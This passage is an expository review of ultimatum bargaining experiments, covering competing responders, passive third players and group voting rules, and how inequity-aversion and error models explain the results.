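Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments*, offer another explanation. When several responders compete for one offer, at least one player gets nothing, so no agreement can be equal. They suggest that people care much less about equality when it is out of reach, which would make responders accept lower offers even when they expect to be decisive. The Fehr-Schmidt formula allows for some of this, since a responder with a = 1 and b = 0.6 accepts anything from 29% if her single rival is certain to refuse, compared with 33% when she has no rival. Once beliefs are included, the Zurich regressions show at most a small effect of this kind, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule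 out a moderate one.

### What the proposers made of it

Proposers adjusted fairly well to the lower risk of rejection. In the two-player game, an offer of 50 earned the most on average, and offers slightly below that earned almost as much. With five responders, the best offer was 5, which was also the most common, making up a third of all offers. With two responders, an offer of 5 earned the most on average, but 20 earned only slightly less. Few proposers tried 5, so its average is unreliable, while 21% of all offers were exactly 20.

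In the last ten rounds, most offers were close to those that earned the most. In the two-player game, 69% of offers were between 40 and 50. With two responders, 67% were between 15 and 25, and with five responders, 80% were between 5 and 15. With two proposers, 61% were between 60 and 80, and offers of 65 and 70 earned the most.

A proposer who wanted to earn as much as possible would have made much the same choices, so we cannot tell from these offers how many proposers were selfish. But the offers suggest that proposers understood, or learned, how much less they now had to fear from a refusal.

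### The missing twenty points

The inequity aversion model fits worst in the game with two proposers. It predicts that, as in the nine-bidder market, even proposers who dislike inequality will outbid each other until the responder has nearly everything. The only exceptions are proposers or responders with b above two thirds, who are probably rare. Yet the proposers who made a deal in the last round kept 22 points on average, while the model predicts at most two.

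The prediction of 98 assumes that the responder always takes the higher offer and that the rival proposer always offers an amount at the top of the range. Neither assumption held in Zurich. Proposers who offered between 50 and 97 should have lost every time according to the model, but they often won.

A small amount of error is enough to break the extreme equilibrium. Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2003), in *Fairness and the Power of Competition*, an earlier version of the study, give an example in which the responder takes the lower offer 5% of the time. Suppose both proposers offer 99. Each has an even chance of keeping one point, so he earns half a point on average. If one drops to 50, he wins only 5% of the time but keeps 50 points when he does, so he earns 2.5 points on average, five times as much.

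A rival proposer's errors also give a proposer reason to offer less. If he expects his rival to offer between 60 and 80, he is certain to win with 81, provided that the responder takes the higher offer. He then keeps 19 points, whereas an offer of 98 would leave him only 2. His lower offer in turn gives the rival less reason to offer a high amount. Fischbacher and colleagues describe this as a snowballing effect that pushes both offers away from the top.

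The same reasoning may explain why bids rose to $9.95 or $10 in the four-country market but stopped short of the maximum in the Zurich game. The seller in the four-country market could not accept a lower bid by mistake, and each buyer's eight rivals were unlikely to all bid low at the same time. This explanation fits both results, but it is a guess, because nobody has varied these two features separately in the Zurich design.

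### Combining fairness and errors

Fischbacher and colleagues then combined the two models. Players in the combined model have Fehr-Schmidt utilities but choose with logistic errors. The researchers kept the 1999 calibration unchanged, which fixed the proportions of the four types and their values of a and b, so only the error parameter μ remained free. They estimated a single value of μ from the offers in the last ten rounds of all four games, and did the same for a model with purely selfish players.

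The estimated noise, μ, was 0.24 francs in the combined model and 0.48 in the selfish one. To test the difference in fit, the researchers drew 100 new samples from their groups of students and re-estimated both models on each. The combined model fitted the offers better in every sample.

The selfish model fails mainly in the two-player game. It produces an average offer of 40 only if μ is so large that a big share of proposers would offer more than half, and almost none did. It predicts offers well when responders compete, about as accurately as the combined model. Inequity aversion without errors fits the two-player game closely but predicts an offer of 4 with five responders, when the actual average in the last round was 13.8. Only the combined model reproduces the offers with two proposers, since the selfish model with errors spreads them too widely and inequity aversion alone puts all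 of them at 98 or above.

Both inequity aversion and errors are also needed to explain how responders behave. Inequity aversion explains why refusal rates can exceed 50% and why they fall as rivals are added, which errors by selfish players cannot produce. Errors explain the scatter in the data, for example among proposers who would all make the same offer under the pure fairness model.

### Whether such a model could fit anything

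Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok proved in 2008 that quantal response equilibrium, a model that adds noise to players' choices, can match any set of data if the researcher is free to choose how the noise is distributed. A good fit would then be no evidence for the model.

Fischbacher and colleagues acknowledge the result and reply that they gave up this freedom. They used the standard logistic errors throughout, did not adjust the fairness parameters, and required μ to be the same in all four games, since choosing a different value for each would have let them produce any pattern of differences between the games. With these restrictions the model can fail, and the version with selfish players did, because it predicted that refusals would increase with more rivals.

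The 2003 version contains an even stronger test, because the model predicted the results of one game without being adjusted to fit them. Fischbacher and colleagues picked the error parameter by rough trial and error, applied it to the three games with a single proposer, and then used the same value for the game with two proposers. The predictions were close to the results. The model predicted an average accepted offer of 83, and the actual average in the last round was 78. It predicted that 64.5% of offers would be between 60 and 80, and 61% were.

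The 1999 calibration came from earlier ultimatum experiments, so its success with the two-player game mostly repeats older findings, as the researchers say. They chose the logistic form because it is easy to work with, and where several equilibria were possible, they reported the one with the highest offers. They estimated μ from the offers alone, so the model fits offers more closely than refusals. None of this affects the main comparison between the models, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the precise values of a, b and μ.

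Fischbacher and colleagues chose the Fehr-Schmidt version of fairness for their combined model because its predictions are easy to compute. Theories in which people want to punish unkind behaviour, and do not care about unequal payoffs as such, also imply that a responder has less reason to reject an offer when a rival will accept it, because the proposer then goes unpunished. The combined model's success therefore does not favour the Fehr-Schmidt version over these theories.

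### Other experiments with competing responders

Güth, Marchand and Rullière published an earlier experiment with competing responders in 1998. Their players divided 50 French francs over five rounds, and each responder stated her minimum acceptable offer before seeing the actual one. By the last round, the average minimum was below 5% of the sum, and 71% of responders named exactly zero. Offers had fallen to an average of 15%, and none was above 25%. Proposers never learned the responders' minimums, so they must have guessed that low offers would be accepted.

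These responders were much more willing to accept low offers than those in Zurich, half or more of whom refused offers below 10. The difference may come from the rule for choosing among responders who accept. According to Güth and Kocher, the responder with the lowest minimum got the offer, while Fehr and Schmidt describe a random draw. If the lowest minimum won, responders had a reason to undercut their rivals whatever they thought about fairness. That would explain the many zeros and make them weaker evidence of whether responders thought refusing was futile.

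*Reinforcement and Directional Learning in the Ultimatum Game with Responder Competition* (Grosskopf, 2003) compared the two-player game with a version in which one proposer faced three responders. Proposers demanded similar amounts in both at first, but demands became significantly higher with three responders over time. This differs somewhat from Zurich, where offers were already ordered by the amount of competition in the first round (p = 0.04). That early difference is one of the reasons the 2003 version of the Zurich paper rejects explanations based on learning alone, since participants had no earlier rounds to learn from.

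But learning clearly played a part in both experiments, and Grosskopf's result bears on what kind it was. Reinforcement learning, which Roth and Erev used to explain the nine-bidder market, could not track the changes in demands. The changes matched directional learning, in which a player works out after each round which way he should have moved. If a proposer demands 60 and succeeds, reinforcement makes him more likely to demand 60 again, whereas directional learning leads him to consider whether he could have had 65. With three responders, proposers can keep raising their demands in this way for much longer before a refusal stops them. Roth and Erev's models would therefore need to be extended to cover this game.

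In *Ultimatum game with responder competition*, Hauert reports a small experiment with 30 players in six groups, each with one proposer and four responders. The average offer was 9.5, lower than with five responders in Zurich, though six offers are too few for a reliable comparison. Only one of the eight responders offered a single point accepted it, and two of eight refused an offer of 20. Hauert's responders were therefore no more selfish than those in Zurich, and very low offers remained risky for the proposer even though any of four responders could accept.

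The order in which responders answer can matter too. Marchand (2001), in *Envie et réciprocité dans un jeu d'ultimatum concurrentiel*, studied a game with one proposer and two responders in which the second responder plays only if the first refuses. The first responder can therefore punish the proposer, but doing so gives her rival a chance to earn something. Marchand found that envy between the two responders was decisive for the outcome and erased the fairness between proposer and responders usually seen in the two-player game. This went against the inequity-aversion theories Marchand was testing. The Fehr-Schmidt formula would need separate weights for rivals and proposers to describe responders who resent a rival's success more than a proposer's.

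## A third player who has no say

Unlike the rival responders in Zurich, a passive player can neither accept nor refuse an offer. The proposer divides the sum among himself, a responder and a passive player, but only the responder can accept or refuse the division, so a proposer who wants a deal needs to satisfy only her. The passive player's share depends on the proposer's generosity and on whether he expects the responder to refuse a division that is good for her but bad for the passive player.

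### Buying off the responder

Güth and van Damme (1998), in *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining*, ran this game with 216 students in Tilburg. The proposer had 120 points, worth 12 guilders, and had to give each player at least 5. Before answering, the responder saw either the whole division, only her own share, or only the passive player's share, and all three players knew which of these she saw. Half of the students played under all three conditions in turn, and the other half played under only one. Partners changed every round.

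When the responder saw the whole division, she got about 40 points in the later rounds and the passive player about 10, which left the proposer about 70. When she saw only her own share, she still got about a third of the sum, but the passive player's share fell close to the minimum of 5. When she saw only the passive player's share, her own share fell sharply and was on average smaller than the passive player's. Güth and van Damme concluded that proposers had no intrinsic interest in fair outcomes, and that fairness is a norm people follow when somebody can check on them. The passive player is much like the recipient in a dictator game, but got only 8% of the 120 points when the responder saw the whole division, far below the 28% that dictators give on average.

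Responders refused 39 of 540 divisions, or 7%, less than half the average rate in two-player games. Among the students who met all three conditions, responders refused 1 of 108 divisions they saw in full, 3 of 108 when they saw only their own share, and 18 of 108 when they saw only the passive player's share. In that last condition, they turned down high shares for the passive player as well as low ones. Güth and van Damme think responders used the passive player's share to guess their own, taking a low number as a sign of a greedy proposer and a fairly high one as a sign of a proposer who was only pretending to be generous. Güth and van Damme found no refusal that they could attribute to a low share for the passive player.

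This is weak evidence that responders don't care about the passive player, because refusing would have lost them points without helping the passive player. The typical division gave 70 points to the proposer, 40 to the responder and 10 to the passive player, and a refusal would have left all three with nothing.

In an earlier experiment, the proposer could not pay the responder separately. Oppewal and Tougareva (1992), in *A three-person ultimatum game to investigate effects of differences in need*, had 24 students at a summer school in Linz divide 300 Austrian shillings, then about $25. If the responder accepted an offer, a third person received 10%, 50% or 90% of it, depending on the condition. Proposers tried to keep 155.90 shillings on average, compared with 187.50 in a version without the third person, so the average total offer was 48% of the sum instead of 37.5%. They tried to keep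 the least when the responder and the third person would share the offer equally, the only condition in which all three could earn the same.

Adding the third person did not make responders significantly more demanding. They would let the proposer keep at most 208.50 shillings, compared with 222.50 without the third person. Their own share of the offer seems to have mattered more. When responders would receive 90% of the offer, they let the proposer keep up to 225.60 shillings, but when they would receive only 10%, the limit was 178.50. Rejecting an offer of 100 shillings costs a responder 90 shillings in the first case and 10 in the second. With 12 responders answering many questions each, these differences are less certain than they look, but they suggest that people reject offers more readily when they lose less money by doing so.

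### Two ways of counting a third person

In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, the passive player is one of two people with whom the responder compares herself. Bolton and Ockenfels published a different theory in 2000, which they called ERC, for equity, reciprocity and competition. In it, a player cares about her own money and about her share of all the money that the players receive:

Uᵢ = v(xᵢ, σᵢ), where σᵢ = xᵢ / (x₁ + … + xₙ), or 1/n if everybody gets nothing.

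A player prefers more money to less. For any given amount of money, she is happiest when her share σ is 1/n, and less happy the further it is from 1/n in either direction. A responder may therefore prefer to reject a small share and leave everyone with nothing, which counts as an equal split.

The theories differ on whether a responder cares how the rest of the money is split between the other two players. Suppose she receives $5 out of $15. In the Bolton-Ockenfels theory, she has her third, and it makes no difference to her whether the other two have $5 each or the proposer has $10 and the passive player nothing. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, the second division puts her $5 behind one player and $5 ahead of the other, so her utility is 5 − 2.5a − 2.5b instead of 5. With a = 4 and b = 0.6, that is −6.5, and she refuses. More generally, if the proposer has more than she does and the passive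 player has less, moving a dollar from the proposer to the passive player raises her utility by (a+b)/2 in the Fehr-Schmidt formula and leaves it unchanged in the Bolton-Ockenfels theory.

Even so, under the Fehr-Schmidt formula a responder never refuses purely for the passive player's sake. If her share equals the proposer's, guilt lowers her utility by at most b/2 times her own share, which is less than the share itself, so she accepts. Sympathy for the passive player can lead her to refuse only if she already envies the proposer.

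Bolton and Ockenfels argued in 1998 that the Tilburg results supported their theory, because responders there never refused a third of the sum or more, while responders in two-player games often refuse offers below 40%. The Fehr-Schmidt formula makes nearly the same prediction. If the proposer gets 70 points, the responder 40 and the third player 10, the responder's utility is 40 − 15a − 15b, which is negative only for the most envious tenth of responders in the original calibration.

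### A consolation prize for the bystander

If either theory is right, a responder should be less willing to refuse an offer when refusing would leave her worse off than somebody else. Kagel and Wolfe (2000) tested this in *Tests of Difference Aversion to Explain Anomalies in Simple Bargaining Games*, the draft of an article they published in 2001, by paying the passive player after a refusal. The proposer divided $15 among himself and two others, one of whom was then chosen at random to respond. If the responder refused, she and the proposer got nothing, but the other player received $0, $1, $3 or $12, depending on the session. The 117 participants, mostly students in Pittsburgh, played ten rounds. Because the proposer did not know who would respond, he could not win acceptance by favoring the responder over the other player, and 71% of offers gave both the same amount.

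Suppose the proposer offers $3 to each of the other two players and keeps $9. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, a responder who accepts is $6 behind the proposer and level with the other player, so her utility is 3 − 3a. If she refuses and the prize is c dollars, she is behind only the prizewinner, and her utility is −ac/2. She accepts when a ≤ 6/(6−c), and always accepts if the prize is $6 or more. In the Bolton-Ockenfels theory, accepting gives her $3 and a fifth of the total. If she refuses and there is no prize, she gets no money but her share counts as equal, which she may prefer. With any prize, refusing leaves her with no money and a share of zero, so she accepts.

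| Prize after a refusal | Who refuses $3 (Fehr-Schmidt) | Who refuses $3 (Bolton-Ockenfels) | Actual refusals of offers from $2.75 to $3.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | anyone with a above 1 | anyone who dislikes a one-fifth share enough | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| $1 | anyone with a above 1.2 | nobody | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| $3 | anyone with a above 2 | nobody | 7 of 31 (23%) |
| $12 | nobody | nobody | 15 of 53 (28%) |

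Both predictions failed. In the session with the $12 prize, 193 offers would have left the responder less far behind if accepted than if refused, but responders still refused 39 of them. Over all offers, they refused 22% when the prize was $12 and 21% when there was none. Kagel and Wolfe had not expected the exact predictions to hold, but they were surprised that the prize had so little effect.

The overall rates understate the effect somewhat, because proposers in the session without a prize happened to make many more even offers, which responders almost never refuse. For offers of about $3, $3.50 and $4, responders refused roughly twice as often without a prize as with one. Regressions that hold the offer constant also show a small and only marginally significant drop in refusals when there was a prize. The drop does not grow with the prize and is smallest at $12, where it should be largest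 under the Fehr-Schmidt formula.

In a further session with 21 participants, each started with $15, and the third player lost $10 if the responder refused. Kagel and Wolfe thought people might hesitate to hurt a bystander, even if they didn't mind helping one. Responders refused 14% of offers, slightly fewer than before, but the difference was not significant after controlling for offer size. Some responders may have considered only the proposer and themselves. Others may have wanted to punish the proposer for deliberately making a low offer, and accepted the harm to the bystander as a side effect.

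Bereby-Meyer and Niederle (2005), in *Fairness in bargaining*, designed pairs of games with the same payoffs but different people receiving them. In one game, the proposer divided $10 between himself and the responder, and a refusal paid a third player $0, $5 or $10. In the other, he divided the $10 between the responder and the third player, and a refusal paid him instead. Suppose the offer is $2 and a refusal pays $10. In both games, accepting gives the responder $2 and the other two players $8 and $0, while refusing gives her $0 and the other two $10 and $0. Any theory based only on payoffs must predict the same response in both games.

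Among the 90 participants, responders were more likely to refuse low offers when a refusal would pay the third player than when it would pay the proposer. They were also less likely to refuse when a refusal would give the proposer $5 or $10 than when it would give him nothing. A wish to punish the proposer does not explain every refusal, however. Some responders refused even when the proposer had divided all the money between the other two players and a refusal paid nobody, so that he earned nothing either way. They gave up their own money and wiped out the third player's, perhaps because they resented the third player's larger share.

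### What the other responder was offered

A responder may also compare herself with another responder. In *Outside Options and Social Comparison in 3-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments*, Knez and Camerer (1995) had each proposer make offers to two responders at the same time, dividing a separate $10 with each. A refusal in one game did not affect the other. If an offer was refused, the players received known payments, which were $2 for one responder and $4 for the other. Responders refused about half of all offers, far more than in similar experiments, and still did so in the fifth and last trial. Knez and Camerer attributed this to the outside payments, which let each side interpret the amount being divided in its own favour.

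Half of the responders demanded more when they knew that the other responder was being offered more. This is hard to explain with either theory of unequal payoffs. Suppose a responder has less than both the proposer and the other responder, and the proposer gives the other responder one more dollar. She is now a dollar further behind the other responder but a dollar closer to the proposer, and the Fehr-Schmidt formula gives both gaps the same weight. Her total envy is unchanged, whether she accepts or refuses, so the other offer should not affect her answer. The Bolton-Ockenfels theory also predicts no effect, because the total payoff has not changed.

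According to Otto and Dittmer (2019), in *Simultaneous but independent ultimatum game*, some of Knez and Camerer's responders did the opposite and settled for less as the other responder's offer rose. Both reactions make sense, depending on whether a responder compares herself mainly with the other responder or with the proposer. As the other offer rises, her gap with the other responder grows while her gap with the proposer shrinks.

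Ho and Su (2008), in *A Theory of Peer-induced Fairness in Games*, measured the comparison with a fellow responder more directly. A proposer played two ultimatum games with different responders, each over 100 points worth $1. Before the second game, the proposer and the second responder saw the first offer with a random error of up to 20 points either way. The second responder guessed the first offer, earning 10 points if she was right, and then received her own offer. The 57 students played 24 rounds, with new groups and roles each time.

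The second responder refused 42 of the 180 offers (23%) that were lower than her guess of what the first responder had been offered, and 11 of the 276 (4%) that were equal to it or higher. Part of this difference arises because offers below the guess tend to be low. Ho and Su therefore ran a regression that holds the offer constant, and the guess still mattered (p = 0.02). They estimated that believing the first responder had been offered ten points more cut the odds of acceptance by about a fifth.

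They then fitted a utility function with two kinds of envy:

U = s − δ · max(0, (100 − s) − s) − ρ · max(0, g − s),

where s is the second responder's offer, g is her guess about the first one, and δ and ρ are the weights on falling behind the proposer and the first responder. The estimates were 0.49 for δ and 1.33 for ρ. With these numbers, a responder who believes the first offer was 20 points accepts anything from 25. If she believes it was 40, she wants 31, and if she believes it was 50, she wants 35. Proposers seem to have expected something like this, because they offered the second responder more when her guess was higher. In the published article, Ho and Su (2009), in *Peer-Induced Fairness in Games*, put the weight on the other responder at twice the weight on the proposer, and estimated that half of the students cared about fairness at all.

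The formula drops the comparison with the first responder if the second one refuses. But refusing takes nothing from the first responder and leaves the second with zero, even further behind. Someone who only disliked having less than her peer would accept, so these refusals look more like objections to unequal treatment by the proposer. The experiment may also have drawn unusual attention to the comparison, because every responder had to think about the first offer just before she received her own.

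Comparisons can affect responders even when no other responder is getting a better deal. Otto and Dittmer had one responder receive separate offers from two proposers, and she could accept both. She was more likely to refuse an offer when it was the lower of the two. She seems to have learned from the higher offer what she could expect. Some of these refusals may have been tactical, because in part of the experiment the same three people played together for 20 rounds and a refusal could push the lower proposer to offer more. In Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), *Social Comparisons in Ultimatum Bargaining*, responders learned the average offer before they answered. Proposers then offered more, and responders were more likely to refuse an offer of a given size. Telling responders that the sum was $30, when it could have been $15 or $30, had about the same effect. Both kinds of information help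 a responder judge whether the proposer has treated her badly.

### Refusing on somebody else's behalf

Responders clearly use information about other people to decide whether an offer is good enough for themselves, but in the experiments with a passive player there is little sign that they also reject offers because they are bad for somebody else. A 1999 experiment by Okada and Riedl had a similar result. Proposers could leave one of two responders out of the deal, and they often did so when it was profitable. The responder who was still included did not punish them for it.

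The best evidence that some people do object comes from *Social Preferences in Three-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Riedl and Výrašteková, 2002). Its 44 responders in Vienna played in pairs, and either member could block the proposer's division of about $20. Each responder marked on a grid which combinations of shares for herself and the other responder she would accept. When a refusal left all three players with nothing, half of the responders considered only their own share. Ten refused divisions that gave the other responder too little, five refused those that gave the other responder too much, and four accepted only divisions close to equal.

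Proposers treated the two responders identically in 60 of 66 proposals, so a responder who promised to reject a good share for the other's sake rarely had to give up any money. The grid is also a form of the strategy method, which tends to make responders more demanding.

Concern for the other responder was also fragile. In another version, a responder who refused passed their share to the other responder. Only four people then refused divisions that gave the other responder too little, and eight refused divisions that gave her too much. On average, responders accepted 63% of the possible divisions, compared with 55% when a refusal left everybody with nothing. Few responders followed any one theory across all the versions. Six behaved as if they cared only about their own money, one fitted the predictions of Bolton-Ockenfels, and none fitted those of Fehr-Schmidt.

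The cost of refusing could explain why so few people act on a concern for others. Otto and Dittmer describe a 2015 experiment by Bosch-Rosa in which the responder's own payment was fixed, so refusing cost her nothing. Responders often refused offers that gave the passive player more than half the sum. People are evidently willing to block a division that does not affect their own payment if they can do it for free. But these refusals took money away from the passive player, so they are better evidence of a dislike of lopsided divisions than of a wish to protect the weak.

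Social distance seems to matter less than one might expect. The passive player is usually an anonymous stranger, and a responder might do more for somebody from her own town or country. In *Distributive fairness in an intercultural ultimatum game*, Goerg, Güth and colleagues (2008) connected participants at different sites in a game with a passive player, with some groups local and others spanning regions or countries. Proposers were more selfish at some sites than at others, but neither proposers nor responders meaningfully changed their choices according to where the other players came from. This was a weak test of responders, because the sum was either 80 or 120 and only the proposer knew which, so a responder could not always tell whether the proposer had been greedy.

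People do sometimes pay to punish unfairness to a stranger, as in the third-party punishment game that Henrich and colleagues ran. But punishing was cheaper there than in Tilburg, and it took nothing from the person treated badly. Responders may therefore have noticed the unfairness to the passive player but accepted anyway, because a veto is a costly and clumsy way to help somebody. None of these experiments varied the cost of refusing while keeping the proposed division the same for all three players, which would distinguish indifference from unwillingness to pay.

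## Responders who must accept or refuse together

A passive player has to rely on somebody else to reject a bad division, but when a group of responders votes on one offer, every recipient has a say. If at least M of them accept, all the responders share the offer equally, including any who voted against it. Otherwise nobody gets anything. With n players there are n−1 responders, so M can range from 1, where one acceptance is enough, to n−1, where the vote must be unanimous.

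Suppose each of four responders would independently accept a certain offer with probability 0.7. The chance that the offer goes through depends heavily on M.

| Acceptances needed (M) | Chance that the offer goes through | Chance that a given responder is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

If one acceptance is enough (M = 1), the offer fails only if all four responders refuse, a probability of 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. If all four must accept (M = 4), it passes with a probability of 0.7⁴, or 24%. Adding responders widens the gap. With nine, the offer is almost certain to pass if one acceptance is enough, but has only a 4% chance if all nine must accept.

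With M = 1, the proposer needs only one acceptance, as in the Zurich game with several responders. But here a responder gets the same share as everybody else however she votes, so refusing does not leave the money to a rival.

### Why everybody might refuse

In *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents*, Santos, Pacheco and colleagues (2019) state that this game has the same subgame-perfect equilibrium as the two-player game, in which the proposer makes the lowest possible offer and the responders accept it. This is true when M = 1, but it needs an extra assumption when M is larger.

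If an offer needs at least two acceptances to pass (M ≥ 2), unanimous refusal is an equilibrium of the vote, however good the offer is. A responder who expects all the others to refuse gets nothing whether she accepts or refuses, because one acceptance is too few. If M = 1, unanimous refusal is not an equilibrium, because a responder who accepted alone would get her share.

Subgame perfection only requires the vote to be in equilibrium after every possible offer. The responders could therefore all refuse anything below 60% and all accept 60% or more, and the proposer's best reply would be to offer 60%. The same reasoning works for any other threshold. Subgame perfection rules out such threats in the two-player game, where a lone responder would gain by accepting 59%, but not in the group vote, where no responder gains by changing only their own vote.

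The near-zero prediction returns if nobody plays a weakly dominated strategy, meaning a choice that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. Refusing a positive offer is weakly dominated because accepting pays more when the responder's choice decides the outcome and the same otherwise. If everybody rules out refusing, all the responders accept any positive offer, so the proposer offers the smallest coin. Halko and Seppälä (2006), in *Ultimatum Game Experiments*, use this step for two responders who must both accept, noting that accepting always yields at least as much as refusing.

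Voting in turn would also remove the problem, as long as each responder saw the earlier votes. A last voter whose vote would decide the outcome would accept, the voter before her could predict this, and so on back to the first. In the experiments described here, responders voted without seeing one another's votes.

### One vote or all of them: an online experiment

Santos and colleagues recruited 400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They assigned 100 to each of four versions of the game, which had groups of 5 or 10 players and required either one responder or all of them to accept. Participants had to pass a test on the rules before stating what they would offer as proposer and the minimum they would accept as responder, both as a share of the whole sum. The researchers formed random groups from these answers and paid a fixed 40 cents plus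 a bonus of up to 60 cents.

| Players | Acceptances needed | Mean offer to the group | Mean offer per responder | Mean minimum acceptable offer to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 of 4 | 27.9% | 7.0% | 17.9% |
| 5 | 4 of 4 | 32.8% | 8.2% | 21.8% |
| 10 | 1 of 9 | 26.5% | 2.9% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 9 of 9 | 35.4% | 3.9% | 23.4% |

Proposers offered significantly more when the responders had to be unanimous than when one acceptance was enough, in groups of both 5 and 10. Responders also demanded slightly more under unanimity, but the difference was significant only in groups of 5 (p = 0.12 in groups of 10). Group size had no consistent effect. The larger groups received lower offers when one acceptance was enough and higher offers under unanimity, but both differences could be due to chance.

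Even the highest of these offers was far from equal, although Santos and colleagues describe the stricter rule as making people fairer. When nine responders share 35.4% of the sum, each gets about 4%, while the proposer keeps almost 65%. An equal split among ten players would give the nine responders 90%.

Many participants may have treated the group as a single opponent. *Evolution of collective fairness in complex networks through degree-based role assignment* (2021) describes two ways a responder might judge a group offer: by her own share, or by the total regardless of how many people will divide it. A responder who wanted a fixed amount for herself would have had to demand more than twice as much in total for nine responders as for four. The online responders demanded about the same total in both cases, so most were probably not seeking a fixed amount each.

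Proposers also seem to have adjusted too little to the unanimity rule. This can be checked roughly by assuming that minimum acceptable offers followed a bell curve with the mean and spread that Santos and colleagues report. The average offer in unanimous groups would then have passed about 42% of the time with four responders and 15% with nine, earning the proposer 29% and 10% of the sum on average. Offering half would have passed about 95% and 79% of the time and earned 47% and 39%. Proposers may not have realised how likely it is that at least one person in nine will object. They made a single decision and got no feedback, so they could not learn from refusals. In the paper's simulations, where players copy successful strategies, stricter rules also led to higher offers.

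### What a decisive responder should accept

The Fehr-Schmidt formula gives a minimum acceptable offer for this game too. Let the total offer be T, so that each of the n−1 responders gets T/(n−1) and the proposer keeps 1−T. A responder is level with the other responders, so she envies only the proposer. The gap between them is 1 − T − T/(n−1), or 1 − nT/(n−1), and the formula gives it a weight of a/(n−1). Her utility from accepting is

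T/(n−1) − (a/(n−1)) · (1 − nT/(n−1)).

As in the two-player game, a decisive responder accepts when this is at least zero, which means when

T ≥ a(n−1) / ((n−1) + an).

For n = 2 this is a/(1+2a), the threshold from the two-player game. In larger groups, the types in the original calibration demand the following totals.

| Envy (a) | 2 players | 5 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
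| 0.5 | 25% | 31% | 32% |
| 1 | 33% | 44% | 47% |
| 4 | 44% | 67% | 73% |
| Equal split, for comparison | 50% | 80% | 90% |

Under the formula, moderately envious responders demand almost the same in groups of 5 and 10. Each responder's share of a given offer shrinks as the group grows, but so does the weight she puts on her gap with the proposer, because the formula averages over all the other players. If she put the full weight a on that gap whatever the group size, a responder with a = 0.5 would demand 57% in a group of 5 and 75% in a group of 10. The online responders showed no such increase. This is consistent with the averaging, but people who ignored group size would have answered the same way.

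The levels of the demands fit less well. In the calibrated population, the average demand is 29% in groups of 5 and 31% in groups of 10. Under unanimity, the online responders demanded 22% and 23%, which is closer to the calibrated population's 22% in the two-player game.

The threshold does not depend on M because a responder's vote affects payoffs only when it is decisive, and a decisive responder always chooses between the proposed division and zero for everyone. Inequity-averse responders should therefore state the same minimum under every acceptance rule. In the online experiment, the minimums differed between rules by only three or four percentage points.

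The proposer, by contrast, should react strongly to the rule. If one acceptance is enough, a selfish proposer facing the calibrated types should offer next to nothing, because at least one responder is probably selfish too. If the responders must be unanimous, he should offer 44% to a group of four. He should offer 73% to a group of nine, because at least one of them is likely to be from the most envious tenth of the population. Real proposers did offer more when everybody had to accept, but only by five to nine percentage points. They offered more than a selfish proposer would when one acceptance was enough, and less when they needed everybody.

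### The rule changes the outcome more than the votes

The online study compared two extreme rules and did not let people gain experience with the game. *Group Decision-Making and Voting in Ultimatum Bargaining* (Elbittar, Gomberg and Sour, 2011) added majority voting and had students in Mexico City play ten rounds. In the group versions, three proposers faced three responders. Each proposer made an offer, and the computer picked one of the three at random. The responders then voted on it without contact with one another. Since both sides had three members, an offer of 50 out of 100 points was an equal split, as in the two-player game that other students played for comparison.

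If each responder refuses an offer with probability P, three responders together refuse it with a probability that depends on the rule:

- 1 − (1−P)³ if all three must accept;
- 3P² − 2P³ if two must accept;
- P³ if one acceptance is enough.

If each of three responders independently has a 25% chance of refusing an offer, the chance that the group refuses is 58% when all three must accept, 16% when a majority must accept, and 2% when one acceptance is enough. A proposer should therefore offer more than in the two-player game when he needs all three votes and less when he needs only one.

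Under majority voting, whether a proposer should offer more than in the two-player game depends on how risky his two-player offer is. Suppose raising it slightly lowers P, each responder's chance of rejecting, by a small amount d. In the two-player game, the chance of acceptance is 1−P, which grows by the fraction d/(1−P). With a majority vote among three responders, it is (1−P)²(1+2P), which grows by the fraction 6Pd / ((1−P)(1+2P)). The second fraction is larger when 6P is greater than 1+2P, that is, when P is above one quarter. A proposer whose two-player offer has more than a one-quarter chance of rejection should thus raise it when he faces a majority vote, and one whose offer has a smaller chance of rejection should lower it.

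The prediction depends on individuals voting the same way under every rule, and Elbittar and colleagues found no significant difference in individual votes between rules once they held the offer constant (p = 0.82). Group refusals did differ. When all three responders had to accept, individuals voted to refuse 40% of offers between 30 and 34 points, but groups refused 80%. When one acceptance was enough, individuals voted to refuse 54% of these offers, but groups refused only 16%. Each percentage comes from fewer than 20 group decisions, but in regressions on all the data, the two unanimity rules also changed group refusals in the expected directions.

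Proposers offered 44 points on average when they needed all three votes, 40 in the two-player game, and 38 when one vote was enough. Under the one-vote rule, they started at about the two-player level and lowered their offers over the ten rounds. Elbittar and colleagues note that responders unexpectedly refused several early offers under this rule, which may have made proposers cautious for a while.

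The average offer under majority voting was 40, the same as in the two-player game. To check whether some people offered more and others less under majority voting, Elbittar and colleagues had 24 proposers play both games. Those who offered less than others in one game also tended to do so in the other, but the differences between people were only about half as large under majority voting. The researchers took this as support for their model, but the support is weak because people who happen to offer unusually little in one set of rounds usually offer closer to the average in another, even under the same rules.

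Two smaller experiments point the same way. In 1997 Messick, Moore and Bazerman compared the extreme rules with five responders. Offers were slightly higher when the proposer had to satisfy all of them, but there were few observations and the difference was not statistically significant. Halko and Seppälä had 18 students in Helsinki divide 12 euros. With two responders who both had to accept, proposers offered them a total of 44% on average, compared with 30% in the two-player game. Eight of the 18 proposals failed, and in seven of those only one responder had refused.

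### Committees drawn from one group or two

A vote can also bind people who don't take part in it. In *On the Impact of Quotas and Decision Rules in Ultimatum Collective Bargaining*, Feicht, Grimm and colleagues (2015) gave a proposer 100 euros to divide among himself and two groups of three people. He had to treat the members of a group alike but could favour one group over the other. A committee of three of these six people then accepted or refused the whole division, and a refusal left all seven players with nothing.

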